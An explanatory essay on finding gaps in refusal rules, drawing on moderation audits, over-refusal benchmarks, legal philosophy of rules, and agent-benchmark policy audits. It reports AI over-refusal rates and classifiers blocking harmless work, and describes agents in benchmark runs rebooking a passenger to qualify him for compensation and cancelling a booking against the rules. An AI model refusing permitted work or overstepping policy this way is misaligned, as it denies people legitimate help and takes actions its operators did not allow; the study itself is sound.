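Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat. Its AutoMod tool holds back comments it classes as abusive. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod by sending about 300,000 messages to channels they had set up, which nobody outside the team could see. Most of the messages came from four research collections of hateful and harmless text. One program sent the messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those AutoMod held back, along with its stated reason.

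Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22 per cent of the hateful messages. In two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, it caught 6 or 7 per cent. When the researchers replaced the names of the targeted groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that had got through, AutoMod caught all of them. A streamer who looked only at the messages AutoMod held back would see plenty of slurs and might conclude that it worked well.

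AutoMod also blocked messages that Twitch's own guidelines permit. The guidelines allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means to empower people or show affection. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. In these cases, as with the recalled kettle, the filter's result goes against the policy's purpose. However, the cases were deliberately hard and used few phrases, and a model's sentences may not resemble real chat. Across the four collections, AutoMod blocked about 16 per cent of the harmless messages.

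### Filters behind filters

The two recording programs together should have recorded every message, but some messages appeared in neither record. When Shukla and colleagues sent a few of these by hand, Twitch did not deliver them. Most contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that a site-wide filter removes such messages before they reach AutoMod. They could identify the missing messages because they had a list of everything they had sent. A streamer has no such list, so these cases are truncated for her.

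The suspected filter affected some groups more than others. With AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion switched off, early removal accounted for 37.4 per cent of the success in catching hate against Black people, compared with 6.1 per cent for Jewish people and 8.6 per cent for Muslims. One racial slur was especially common among the removed messages. A comparison of how well AutoMod protects different groups would therefore also measure the effect of the earlier filter.

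The refund example also has two filters, because the web form and the agent both enforce the 30-day limit. Suppose the shop adds an exception for recalled products to the agent's instructions. The twelve customers who wrote to the agent about the recall now get their money, and the problem looks solved in the agent's log. But the form still rejects the kettle owners who apply through it. If the shop had instead removed the date check from the form and left the agent's instructions alone, those customers would have reached the agent, and it would have refused them. A tester should try each filter separately, then submit the same request the way a customer would.

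AI companies also put filters around their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and Claude Fable 5.1 for the public. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Fable 5.1 has extra classifiers, and Anthropic says they will continue to block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity uses because the company chose a wide safety margin. Testing Mythos 5.1 alone would miss those blocked uses.

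Weidener and colleagues found signs of a similar arrangement in Anthropic's earlier models, where 99.8 per cent of outright refusals carried the same reason code. They think this reflects the service they used to access the models more than the models' own case-by-case reasoning.

### Harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones

*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request. XSTest, the first test designed to measure it, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Another 200 prompts are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. *OR-Bench* (2025) introduced an automatic way to generate safe prompts that sound dangerous and produced 80,000 of them.

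XSTest has since become too easy to distinguish the best models. AIMS's *XSTest* page, in a Stanford database, lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated. Older and smaller models still differ a great deal on this kind of test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that 21 openly available models refused between 0.26 and 40.70 per cent of harmless prompts from OR-Bench. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (−0.03). Airavata-7B, which refused 40.70 per cent of the harmless prompts, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70 per cent of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both figures were below 1 per cent. A high refusal rate on harmless prompts therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, and a model can be safe without one.

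Developers report low over-refusal rates for their recent models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's 2025 figures, in which Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless test requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05 per cent. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But a month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity coding tests, although it was also better at refusing malicious ones.

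Tests from specialist fields give much higher refusal rates. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) has 31,920 harmless health prompts that come close to forbidden topics such as self-harm. Models tuned for safety often refused up to 80 per cent of the hardest ones. Given the same biological prompts from RefusalBench, 19 models available in May 2026 refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of them. These results are consistent with the developers' low averages, because a general test may include very little specialist work. A model can answer nearly every ordinary question about a sensitive topic and still be of little use to a protein designer.

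RefusalBench also shows why counting refusals isn't enough. Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model's refusals separated risky requests from harmless ones, using Youden's $J$:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{risky}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65 per cent below that of earlier versions, although it was no better at detecting risky requests. Half of the 18 models classed as frontier systems gave hedged but useful answers to the riskiest prompts, which a count of refusals can't capture.

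The score is based on the assumption that a model should refuse the risky prompts. This is debatable, because someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be looking for a treatment. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they had met flat refusals on tasks their field considers routine. That experience helped them see a gap that a general tester might miss, but it also gives them a stake in the result.

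### Cases that testers may not try

Rhodes and Singer did not test 88 of their 489 rules (18.0 per cent) because doing so would have meant asking models for content that the providers' usage policies prohibit. A usage policy can therefore keep cases out of a test as well as a log. All but one of the excluded rules came from the specifications published by OpenAI and Anthropic, which contain many rules about prohibited content. The researchers published their reason for each exclusion, so readers can at least see which rules went untested.

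They argue that leaving these rules out makes the models look less compliant than they are, because the excluded rules mostly require a firm refusal, and leading models follow such rules most reliably. This is plausible for the strongest models, but confirming it would require the prompts that Rhodes and Singer withheld. It is less convincing for weaker models, given Airavata's unsafe answers and the three of the 19 models in RefusalBench that failed to refuse even the prompts included as clear cases for refusal.

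The argument also covers only one kind of error. A model that refuses everything near a prohibited topic will follow a firm-refusal rule perfectly, but it will also turn away people with legitimate questions. So even if the excluded rules would have raised the compliance score, models may still apply them to the wrong requests.

The compliance score also leaves out prompts that a model declines to engage with, much as some bias audits drop refusals. To see how much this mattered, Rhodes and Singer counted every such reply as a violation. The scores of three leading models fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and the ranking did not change.

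Testers who work without permission can lose access. Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts that Shukla and colleagues used, possibly because its fraud protections wrongly flagged them as abuse, and the team needed about 30 accounts to finish. The researchers knew their messages broke Twitch's terms of service, and relied on a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, for legal protection. A company can give outside testers permission in advance, which would make the blocked cases easier to study without opening them to everyone.

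### Complaints and appeals

The owner of the recalled kettle can report a case that a tester would have to imagine. Her complaint can contain facts that the policy's writer never considered, and one well-documented complaint is enough to prove that a gap exists. Complaints are much less useful for estimating how many people a gap affects, because most people who are refused never complain.

In 2018, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mainly to older people. Between 2014 and 2016, patients and health-care providers appealed only about 1 per cent of the insurers' refusals to approve or pay for care. The insurers reversed 75 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

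If every reversed refusal was wrong and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, then 0.75 per cent of all refusals are known to have been wrong and 0.25 per cent right. The other 99 per cent could have been either, so the share of wrongful refusals lies between 0.75 and 99.75 per cent. The 75 per cent reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But a refusal that nobody appealed wasn't necessarily right, since the patient may have been too ill to appeal or may not have known that she could. Reviewing a random sample of these refusals would narrow the range.

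The result of an appeal also depends on the standard the reviewer applies. If a supervisor at the shop checks only whether the agent counted the days correctly, he will reject every appeal about a recalled kettle. The shop would then have a record of rejected appeals that seemed to support the rule.

People also can't appeal until they have received a decision. Customers whom the web form rejects see only an error message and may think they mistyped the date. Those who give up after reading the terms have nothing to appeal. Similarly, a doctor who knows that an insurer won't approve a treatment may never request it, so that patient appears in neither the refusals nor the appeals.

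To find people who never asked, the shop needs a list that doesn't depend on requests, such as its sales records. Suppose it sold 200 of the recalled kettles. It phones 50 of the buyers, chosen at random, and asks whether they wanted a refund after day 30 and, if so, what stopped them. If ten say they wanted one, the shop can estimate that about 40 of the 200 buyers did. With such a small sample, the true number could easily be 25 or 60, but the estimate includes people who don't appear in the refund log.

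Some people would still be missing. The buyer may have given the kettle away, changed her number or ignored the call, and those who answer may not remember what they wanted months ago. A lender would have more trouble finding the right people, because it has no list of those who considered applying for a loan and decided not to. It would have to survey the general public, most of whom would never have wanted a loan.

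## Reading the policy text for missing cases

A phone survey may miss many of the customers who gave up on a late refund, but the 30-day rule describes all of them. A system needs a condition that picks out the cases to refuse before it can apply a prohibition, and a reader can use the same condition to work out which cases are missing from the log. The agent's log contains 50 of the year's 400 late customers, while the words "more than 30 days after a sale" cover all 400 and next year's late customers too.

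A textual reviewer can work from those words in four steps. She writes out the set of cases that meet the rule's condition, states what the rule is for, looks for members of the set that this purpose gives no reason to refuse, and checks whether another clause lets them through. If $B$ is the set of cases that meet the condition, $J$ the cases that the purpose justifies refusing, and $E$ the cases that some other clause allows, the possible gaps are

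$$B \setminus (J \cup E).$$

For the shop, $B$ is every request made more than 30 days after the sale, and the purpose is to stop people from returning things they have already used a lot. Suppose the policy also has a warranty clause that offers a refund if a kettle stops working within a year.

| Late request | Does the purpose justify refusing it? | Does another clause allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
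| The customer is tired of the colour after a year | Yes | No | Correct refusal |
| The kettle stops working on day 60 | No | Yes, the warranty clause | No gap |
| The manufacturer recalls the kettle in the fourth month | No | No | Gap |
| The kettle arrives 35 days after the order | No | No, and "sale" could mean the order or the delivery | Gap |

The reviewer found the last two rows without anyone asking for a refund or the shop paying one. She can also give them to a tester, who then doesn't have to think of the cases.

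The method works only if the rule's condition is precise enough to write out. If the rule told the agent to refuse "unreasonable" requests, or if a model had learned its limits in training, the reviewer would have no clear set of cases to start from.

### Why rules catch the wrong cases

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that gaps like these are normal because a rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose but fits it imperfectly. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it also bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and *under-inclusive* because it lets some reckless adults drive.

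A log can show that a prohibition is too narrow much more easily than it can show that one is too broad. A minimum driving age lets reckless adults drive, and their accidents appear in the statistics. Likewise, a shop's log includes the customer who buys a juicer for a month of parties and returns it on day 29. But a careful fifteen-year-old isn't allowed to drive, so there is no record of how safely they would have driven.

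Schauer also separates two ways of applying a rule. If a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" sign and a well-behaved guide dog arrives, a waiter who treats the sign as a rule of thumb will let the dog in. A waiter who treats the rule as binding will turn it away, even though he can see that the rule gives the wrong result. Schauer thinks only the strict waiter is really following a rule. The shop wants its refund agent to behave like the strict waiter because it doesn't trust a language model to decide which rules to ignore. The agent will therefore apply an over-inclusive rule as written, so somebody has to correct the text.

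An over-inclusive rule isn't necessarily a bad one. DeCew's review of Schauer's work on rules notes that Schauer doesn't regard such rules as defective, although a counterexample raises the question of whether to revise them. The shop may prefer a simple deadline because it is easy to apply and hard to argue with, even knowing that it will disappoint a few deserving customers. The four steps produce a list of possible gaps, and the shop still has to decide which ones to close.

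### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued about how a rule's wording relates to its purpose since 1958, when the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart wrote that the rule plainly forbids cars, but that it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it.

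In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose local patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller thought that cars seem easy to classify only because any likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety, would exclude them.

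Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. The law is over-inclusive because its wording covers the passenger, whom it was not meant to stop, and under-inclusive because its wording misses the man with the blanket, whom it was meant to stop. A reader can see both problems without any arrest records.

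In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) prefers the sleeping example because the passenger was certainly asleep, whereas a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle. He argues against Fuller that words have a meaning apart from the purpose of a particular rule. The truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" covers it, and nobody would have thought of the rule if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead.

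Schauer's view is more useful to a reviewer. If a rule's purpose always determined what its words meant, the words could never conflict with the purpose, and there would be no such gaps to find. Software such as the date check on the shop's web form also applies a rule's words literally, whatever its purpose.

Real laws have produced the same conflict. Schauer cites an officer who was charged under an American statute against obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier. In 1868, the Supreme Court decided that the statute didn't apply to him. New York's law on wills, read literally, also let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered.

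A reviewer could collect court cases like these to learn how rules go wrong, but most disputes never reach a court, so this record is filtered too. Schauer quotes the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1930 that litigated cases bear the same relation to ordinary disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life".

### What the reader has to bring

Hart later explained why rule writers can't avoid such gaps, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). They can't foresee every combination of circumstances, which he called "relative ignorance of fact". They also haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee, which he called "relative indeterminacy of aim". Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have considered whether a child's electric toy car is worth a little noise.

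Both problems affect the refund rule. Its writer did not think of recalls, so he never decided whether the shop or the manufacturer should pay for them. If the reviewer asks him what he intended, he may have no answer. She would then be proposing a new decision instead of recovering an old one, and the policy's owner should make that decision.

The result also depends on how the reviewer states the rule's purpose. If the shop set the deadline so that it could close its accounts 30 days after each sale, refusing a refund for a recalled kettle serves that purpose. She could object that customer safety matters more than closing the accounts on time, but she would then be judging the purpose as well as the rule. Schauer points out that the justification for a rule usually has a deeper justification, so a reviewer who keeps asking why will end up weighing everything the shop cares about. She can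 avoid this by agreeing on a purpose with the policy's owner before looking for gaps.

The reviewer also needs knowledge of the world. Nothing in the words "more than 30 days after a sale" suggests recalls, and a shop that sells greeting cards could use the same sentence for decades without meeting one. She has to know that manufacturers recall appliances, that parcels arrive late and that customers fall ill. Two shops can have the same policy text and different gaps, just as two different worlds can produce the same log. But she can use the text, unlike the log, to identify which cases to think about.

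### Checks that a program can run

A reader can find some faults in a policy without knowing its purpose. A *decision table* lists every combination of the conditions a policy uses, with the result for each. It is complete if every combination has a result, and consistent if no combination has conflicting results. Suppose an early draft of the shop's policy had just two rules: refund anything returned within 30 days, and repair anything faulty.

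| Within 30 days? | Faulty? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | Refund and repair |
| No | Yes | Repair |
| No | No | None |

The second row is a conflict because the shop can't sensibly refund a toaster and repair it, and the last row has no result. A program can find both faults by going through the rows, although each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows.

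The final 30-day rule passes both checks. It has one condition and two rows, one for on-time requests and one for late ones, and each row has a single result. The recalled kettle is in the late row with all the other late requests. The check can show only that the table is complete for the conditions its writer chose. If a reviewer adds a column for recalls, the table gets a separate row for late requests about recalled products, and "refuse" in that row looks wrong to anyone who knows the rule's purpose. A program could have filled in that row, but only after someone had added the column.

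The order of the rules can also cause a fault. A firewall, which decides what network traffic may enter or leave, often goes down a list of rules and applies the first one that matches. If an early rule is broad enough, it catches all the traffic meant for a later one, and the later rule never takes effect. Engineers call this *shadowing*. If $M_k$ is the set of cases that match the condition of rule $k$, the rule can never take effect when

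$$M_k \subseteq M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \dots \cup M_{k-1}.$$

A program can test this from the list of rules alone, while the log is much less helpful. Suppose the shop adds an exception for recalls to a list like this, but puts it below the deadline rule.

| Order | Rule | Times applied in a year | Could it ever apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse any request after day 30 | 50 | Yes |
| 2 | Pay for recalled products after day 30 | 0 | No, because rule 1 always applies first |
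| 3 | Refuse refunds on gift cards | 0 | Yes, but nobody returned a gift card |
| 4 | Pay any other request | 2,000 | Yes |

Rules 2 and 3 both have a count of zero. Twelve of the 50 people refused under rule 1 had mentioned the recall, but a manager might conclude from rule 2's count that no owner of a recalled product asked for a late refund. He could learn otherwise by reading their messages, but not from the counts. Reading the rules in order shows that rule 2 has no effect in its current position, and moving it above rule 1 would fix this.

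### Restrictions that contradict the rules

Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, used exhaustive checking to find a different fault. They studied systems in which a trained model decides who may open which files, but a small trusted program refuses anything on a fixed list, whatever the model decides. Someone has to write that list, usually from a description of the organisation's access policy. Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked whether such lists refuse requests that the policy grants.

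They used five public policies, each with a description in ordinary language and a set of formal rules. A restriction $c$ fails their test if it covers at least one request $x$ that the rules grant:

$$\exists x : c(x) \wedge \mathrm{Grant}(x).$$

Checking the policies required no log of past requests. Each policy comes with a finite set of users, files and operations, so a program could try every combination. The largest policy had 794,250 combinations. Checking all the restrictions took about a tenth of a second on an old laptop.

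One of the researchers read only the descriptions and turned 23 explicit restrictions, such as sentences containing "only", into clauses for the list. Sixteen of the 23 covered requests that the rules grant, with 20 to 7,665 such requests per clause. For example, one description reserves sending, viewing and searching invoices for the sales department, but another rule in the same policy lets auditors read invoices, so copying the description onto the list will block that access.

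The researcher who wrote these clauses also saw the results of the audit, so the team repeated the exercise with three language models that saw only the descriptions and the names of the attributes. Of the models' 109 clauses for explicit restrictions, 63 failed. The most capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, did best, but half of its clauses failed. Every transcriber wrote a faulty clause for the same fifteen sentences, which suggests that the errors come more from how people write policies than from careless reading. The writer of a section uses "only" with that section in mind, but any rule in the policy can grant a request. In about 97 per cent of the conflicts the team could trace, the permission came from a rule other than the one the clause was based on.

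Without the check, the lists would have refused between 16 and 70 per cent of the requests that one policy grants, depending on who wrote the list, and between 55 and 78 per cent of those that another grants. The log would have recorded these as ordinary refusals, and an administrator might have blamed an overcautious model. Testing a random sample of requests can also miss the fault. If a clause wrongly blocks 400 requests out of 600,000, a sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of including none of them.

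Twelve of the 113 clauses that the language models wrote had the opposite problem and covered no possible request. For example, one policy restricts "registered private receivers" of documents, but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. Such a clause passes the main test because a clause that blocks no requests can't block a permitted one. Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore also check that each clause covers at least one possible request.

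The 16 failures out of 23 don't show how common the mistake is in general, because all 23 clauses came from two of the five policies. The other three descriptions contain no explicit restrictions. More fundamentally, the test treats the policy's formal rules as correct, so it can find a restriction that is stricter than the rules but not a rule that is stricter than its purpose. If the shop's rules grant refunds only for 30 days, a clause that refuses all later requests will pass, even though it refuses the owner of the recalled kettle. Policy mining from logs has a similar limit because it also starts from the permissions already in force.

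### Comparing a policy with an outside list

A reviewer can find subjects that a policy's writers forgot by comparing the policy with a list that somebody else wrote. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, built a program called PACE that does this for security policies. It uses a catalogue of 1,007 "controls", or measures that an organisation might need, from NIST, the US standards institute.

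For each control, PACE searches the organisation's policies for the most relevant passages. A language model then decides whether those passages cover the control fully, partly or not at all. If coverage is incomplete, the model lists what is missing and recommends a change. For instance, a policy might require regular reviews of who has access to a system without naming anyone to carry them out. A search for "access review" would find that passage, and a hurried auditor might mark the control as covered.

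Saha and Shukla tested PACE on the policies of two real organisations, which ran to about 80,000 words each. Two security researchers independently judged all 1,007 controls for each organisation and then settled their disagreements. They found that the first organisation's policies fully covered only 11 per cent of the controls and the second's only 13 per cent. The organisations weren't necessarily insecure, since either might follow a practice that it never wrote down.

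With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models tested, PACE's answers matched the experts' on 91 per cent of the controls for the first organisation and 85 per cent for the second. When a model received the policies without the step that searches for relevant passages, agreement fell to 55 and 52 per cent. That is not much better than the 47 and 44 per cent it would have reached by answering "not covered" every time.

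Experts also rated part of PACE's output on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the gaps it identified an average of 4.3 for correctness at the first organisation and 4.1 at the second. Its recommendations scored lower for usefulness, at 3.7 and 3.5. Saha and Shukla suggest that the right change often depends on facts about the organisation that its policies don't contain. For the refund rule, a program could detect that the policy doesn't mention recalls, but the text wouldn't show whether the shop has an agreement with the manufacturer about who pays.

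A full assessment cost about $85 and took four hours, so an organisation could repeat it after every major revision. But the study covers only two organisations, and Saha and Shukla didn't measure whether PACE saves reviewers any time or leads to better policies. Newer models may do better than the hosted ones they used, which were versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The program's most worrying error is marking partial coverage as complete, because the reviewer then has no reason to look further.

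The catalogue also limits what such a program can find. A list of security controls is good for spotting duties that a policy never assigns, but less suited to spotting prohibitions that go too far. The shop could use the same method with a different list, such as the requirements of consumer law or customers' common reasons for late returns. The program would have a good chance of finding the gap if the list included recalls, but without them it could report full coverage while the kettle owners still got no refund.

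### How much to fix

The policy text doesn't show how often a gap matters. The rule applies equally to the owner of a recalled kettle and to a customer who bought one the day before going to prison, so the reviewer needs sales records or a survey to learn which case is common.

She could also go on finding gaps almost indefinitely. If ten yes-or-no facts about a late customer might matter, there are 1,024 kinds of late customer, and with twenty facts there are more than a million. The rule's purpose won't justify refusing some of them, but a policy with an exception for each of those would be hard for the agent to follow. Every new exception could also conflict with an old one or give dishonest customers another false claim to make.

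Schauer describes a way of deciding that considers both the merits of the case and the value of having a rule. A reviewer can choose exceptions the same way. An exception for recalls is easy to defend because the danger is serious and the shop can check the model number against a published list. Illness is harder to verify, so the shop might send those customers to an employee instead of writing a detailed clause for the agent. It could also let the employee approve any late refund that the deadline wasn't meant to prevent. That would help with cases nobody has thought of, but it would make the results harder for customers to predict. Hart thought that every legal system has to compromise between rules people can apply themselves and questions left for an official to decide later.

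Finally, what the shop does may differ from what its policy requires. The text might count the 30 days from delivery while the web form counts them from the order. The agent might overlook a clause, or a supervisor might pay whoever complains most loudly. A reviewer could find the wrong starting date by reading the form's code, but no document would reveal the supervisor's habit. If the shop added a clearly worded exception for recalls and the agent ignored it, someone reviewing only the text would find nothing wrong, while the log would show refusals that the policy no longer allows.

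## Text review and log review tried on the same material

A reviewer who reads only a policy's text can miss an agent that ignores its instructions, and one who reads only the logs can miss customers who never wrote in. Using both methods on the same policy gives some idea of how much each misses. Cao did this with the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent for help. Cao read both policies before looking at how any agent had behaved under them.

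### Seventeen loopholes in two policies

Cao was looking for *loopholes*, meaning places where the text would let a competent agent defend more than one course of action. AI tools helped to suggest candidates, and Cao decided which ones counted. The audit consisted of four tests for each clause, which also work on the shop's refund policy:

| Test | Question | Answer for the 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|
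| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | Yes, "more than 30 days" covers every late request |
| Boundary | Does it settle the edge cases? | No, the 30 days could start with the order or the delivery |
| Composition | Do the clauses combine in only one way? | No, an exchanged kettle might or might not get a new 30 days |
| Assumption | Does it rely on something unstated? | Yes, that late customers have simply changed their minds |

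Only the assumption test could lead a reader to the case of the recalled kettle, and only if the reader thinks of a customer who is late but hasn't changed her mind. Even then, the case would not count as a loophole, because the text gives the agent no choice about it.

The retail audit had a similar result. Choi and colleagues had counted the case of the customer with the broken chair as a policy gap, because the written policy stops her from exchanging it for an identical one. Cao also considered identical exchanges, but listed them among the candidates that were clear in the text or not real ambiguities. That suited Cao's purpose, which was to find where the benchmark's scores are unreliable. But an organisation that audits its policy only for ambiguity will leave out of its findings the clear prohibitions that go too far, which are the errors its log is least likely to reveal.

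The audit found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy. Cao sorts them into kinds:

| Kind of loophole | Example from the airline policy | Found in the text | Confirmed in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy is silent about a situation | May a customer cancel and rebook to get round a ban on changes? | 4 | 1 |
| Silence at the edge: a clause covers the subject but not a particular case | Does a customer who keeps a delayed booking get compensation? | 6 | 3 |
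| Implicit precondition: a rule relies on an idea that the policy never defines | Does a booking made exactly 24 hours ago fall "within the last 24 hours"? | 4 | 0 |
| Compositional ambiguity: nothing settles whether a customer may use two clear rules in sequence | May a customer upgrade a ticket that can't be changed, and then change it? | 3 | 1 |

The fifth kind, conflicting clauses, had one candidate. Cao left it out of the count because the benchmark's expected answer was wrong on any reading of the policy.

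Three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3) each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Where an agent had failed, Cao checked whether it had relied on a particular clause, whether that clause was silent or ambiguous, and whether a competent person could have made the same choice. Cao confirmed five loopholes this way, which affected seven airline tasks. The models succeeded on 37 per cent of attempts at those seven tasks and 51 per cent of attempts at the other airline tasks.

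Text review therefore found everything that the runs confirmed. But the count of 17 depends largely on one person's judgement of which interpretations are defensible, and Cao reports no second audit by an independent reader.

### Why twelve loopholes did not appear

Most of the difference between 17 and 5 comes from questions that never came up, so it doesn't measure how much a record hides. Cao's catalogue marks nine of the twelve unconfirmed loopholes as airline questions that no task raised. For example, the policy doesn't say whether a customer must give a payment method when a change costs nothing, and no task depended on the answer. Another, the 24-hour question, had only a marginal effect. A real airline would probably meet some of these questions as its log grew, but the shop could apply its 30-day rule for decades without recording the outcome of a late refund.

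The two remaining loopholes, both in retail, are the study's clearest example of enforcement keeping gaps out of the logs. They concern whether a customer may cancel or return an order after modifying it, and whether a failed attempt counts towards the limit of one modification or exchange per order. The software gives a modified order a new status and rejects further changes, so the runs would look the same however the agents interpreted the policy.

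Even this example is weaker than it appears, because the catalogue marks both retail loopholes as untested. No task depended on them, so the runs might have looked the same without the software's checks. A tester could see whether a check matters by writing a task in which a customer modifies an order and then tries to return it, and running it with the check on and off. Cao's explanation also fits one loophole better than the other. A change of status explains why nobody can modify an order again after a successful change, but a failed attempt would presumably leave the status unchanged.

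Cao suggests that loopholes affect results when a policy is too complicated for software to enforce. The airline policy warns agents that the software doesn't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. The retail policy is simpler, and its tools make 32 checks, compared with 18 in the airline tools. Cao acknowledges that comparing these two policies can't show whether complexity or the number of checks matters, because they differ in both.

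A gap that software closes may also do no harm. If the retailer wants modified orders to be final, the software decides correctly and only the text needs tidying. But suppose a customer changes the colour of a lamp before it ships, and the lamp arrives broken. If the software rejects her return, it will make the same mistake in every such case. That consistency is enough for reliable benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that the decision is right.

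The review of the runs could also miss ambiguities, because it started from failures. If all three models read an ambiguous clause the way the answer key expected, none would fail and nobody would look into the clause. An ordinary log has no answer key, so a shop's reviewer wouldn't even have a list of failures to start from.

The runs revealed errors that the text could not. In one, GPT-5 concluded that a passenger could get compensation for a delay only if his booking changed, so it changed his flights and then issued a certificate for $150. The amount was correct, but the attempt failed because the flights should have stayed the same. A reader could see that the compensation clause was ambiguous, but would be unlikely to predict that an agent would rebook someone to make him eligible. In other runs, Mistral accepted a customer's false claim to be a gold member, and cancelled a booking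 after concluding that the rules didn't allow cancellation. Reading the policy would not reveal those errors, because the policy was clear.

### Changing the tests and leaving the policy

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later released a new version, τ³-bench. According to Cao's comparison of the files, Sierra changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that the loopholes affected. If Sierra had picked the 29 at random, the chance of including all seven would have been 1.6 per cent. But Sierra and Cao probably both paid most attention to tasks where models did badly. The overlap is good evidence that something was wrong with these tasks, but weaker evidence that ambiguity was the cause.

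Sierra left the policy files unchanged and revised the expected answers or the simulated customers' instructions. In two of the tasks, the customer now refuses the step that would expose the gap, such as upgrading a ticket in order to change it. Scores on these tasks should become steadier, but the policy is as ambiguous as before. Like the shop's web form, the revision keeps the difficult case from reaching the agent.

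The old answer key required the agent to compensate a delayed customer who keeps the booking, and the new one requires it not to. Sierra has adopted the strict reading, which the models mostly followed, while Choi and colleagues had concluded that compensation should not depend on a change to the booking. Reading the policy was enough to find the disputed clause, but neither the text nor the runs could establish what the airline ought to do. Cao drafts a policy sentence that would settle the question by stating that the agent must complete a change or cancellation before paying compensation.

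Cao also says that Sierra gave opposite answers to the same question, because one customer is allowed to upgrade a ticket and then change it while another isn't. This seems overstated, because the second customer now refuses to upgrade at all, so the task doesn't establish whether she could have changed her ticket afterwards. Cao's own proposed rule, that an agent shouldn't suggest this route unless the customer asks for it, gives the expected answer in both tasks.

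### What a document leaves out

Cao's results favour reading, but they can't show how many gaps a reader misses, because nobody has a complete list of the gaps in the airline policy. An experiment with planted defects can measure this. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) reports one that used 47 public software design documents.

The name comes from a workflow that Google supports with a software plugin. An "elephant" is an AI agent that develops a design with a developer over a long conversation. A "goldfish" is an agent in a new session that reviews the finished document without having seen that conversation. This is a good test of whether a newcomer can understand the document, but a clear document can still leave out something the developer and the elephant agreed on.

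For each document, Farrag used AI models to plant nine defects and to write a conversation that might have produced the document. Three defects were decisions that appeared in the conversation but not in the document. Three were conflicts with the conversation, such as a design that lets a command expire after five minutes when the agreed time was 60 seconds. The last three, such as internal contradictions, were visible from the document alone. Opus then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

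| Type of defect | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Visible in the document | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2 per cent results from the study's design, because Farrag had discarded any conflict that a reviewer could detect from the document alone. The omitted decisions were not filtered this way, so the 62.4 per cent is more informative, and it is quite high. An omission often leaves a clue. For example, a software design may require a program to log events but never mention how to stop it writing to the disk during tests. A careful reader may ask about that even if she missed the meeting where someone decided it.

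Rereading a document rarely helps if an omission leaves no clue in it. When two reviews of the document alone had both missed a decision, a third found it in only 11 of 140 cases. Reviews that included the conversation found it in 121 of the same 140. Google's five-stage review of the document alone didn't help either. It took about five times as long as a single review and found 53.9 per cent of the omitted decisions.

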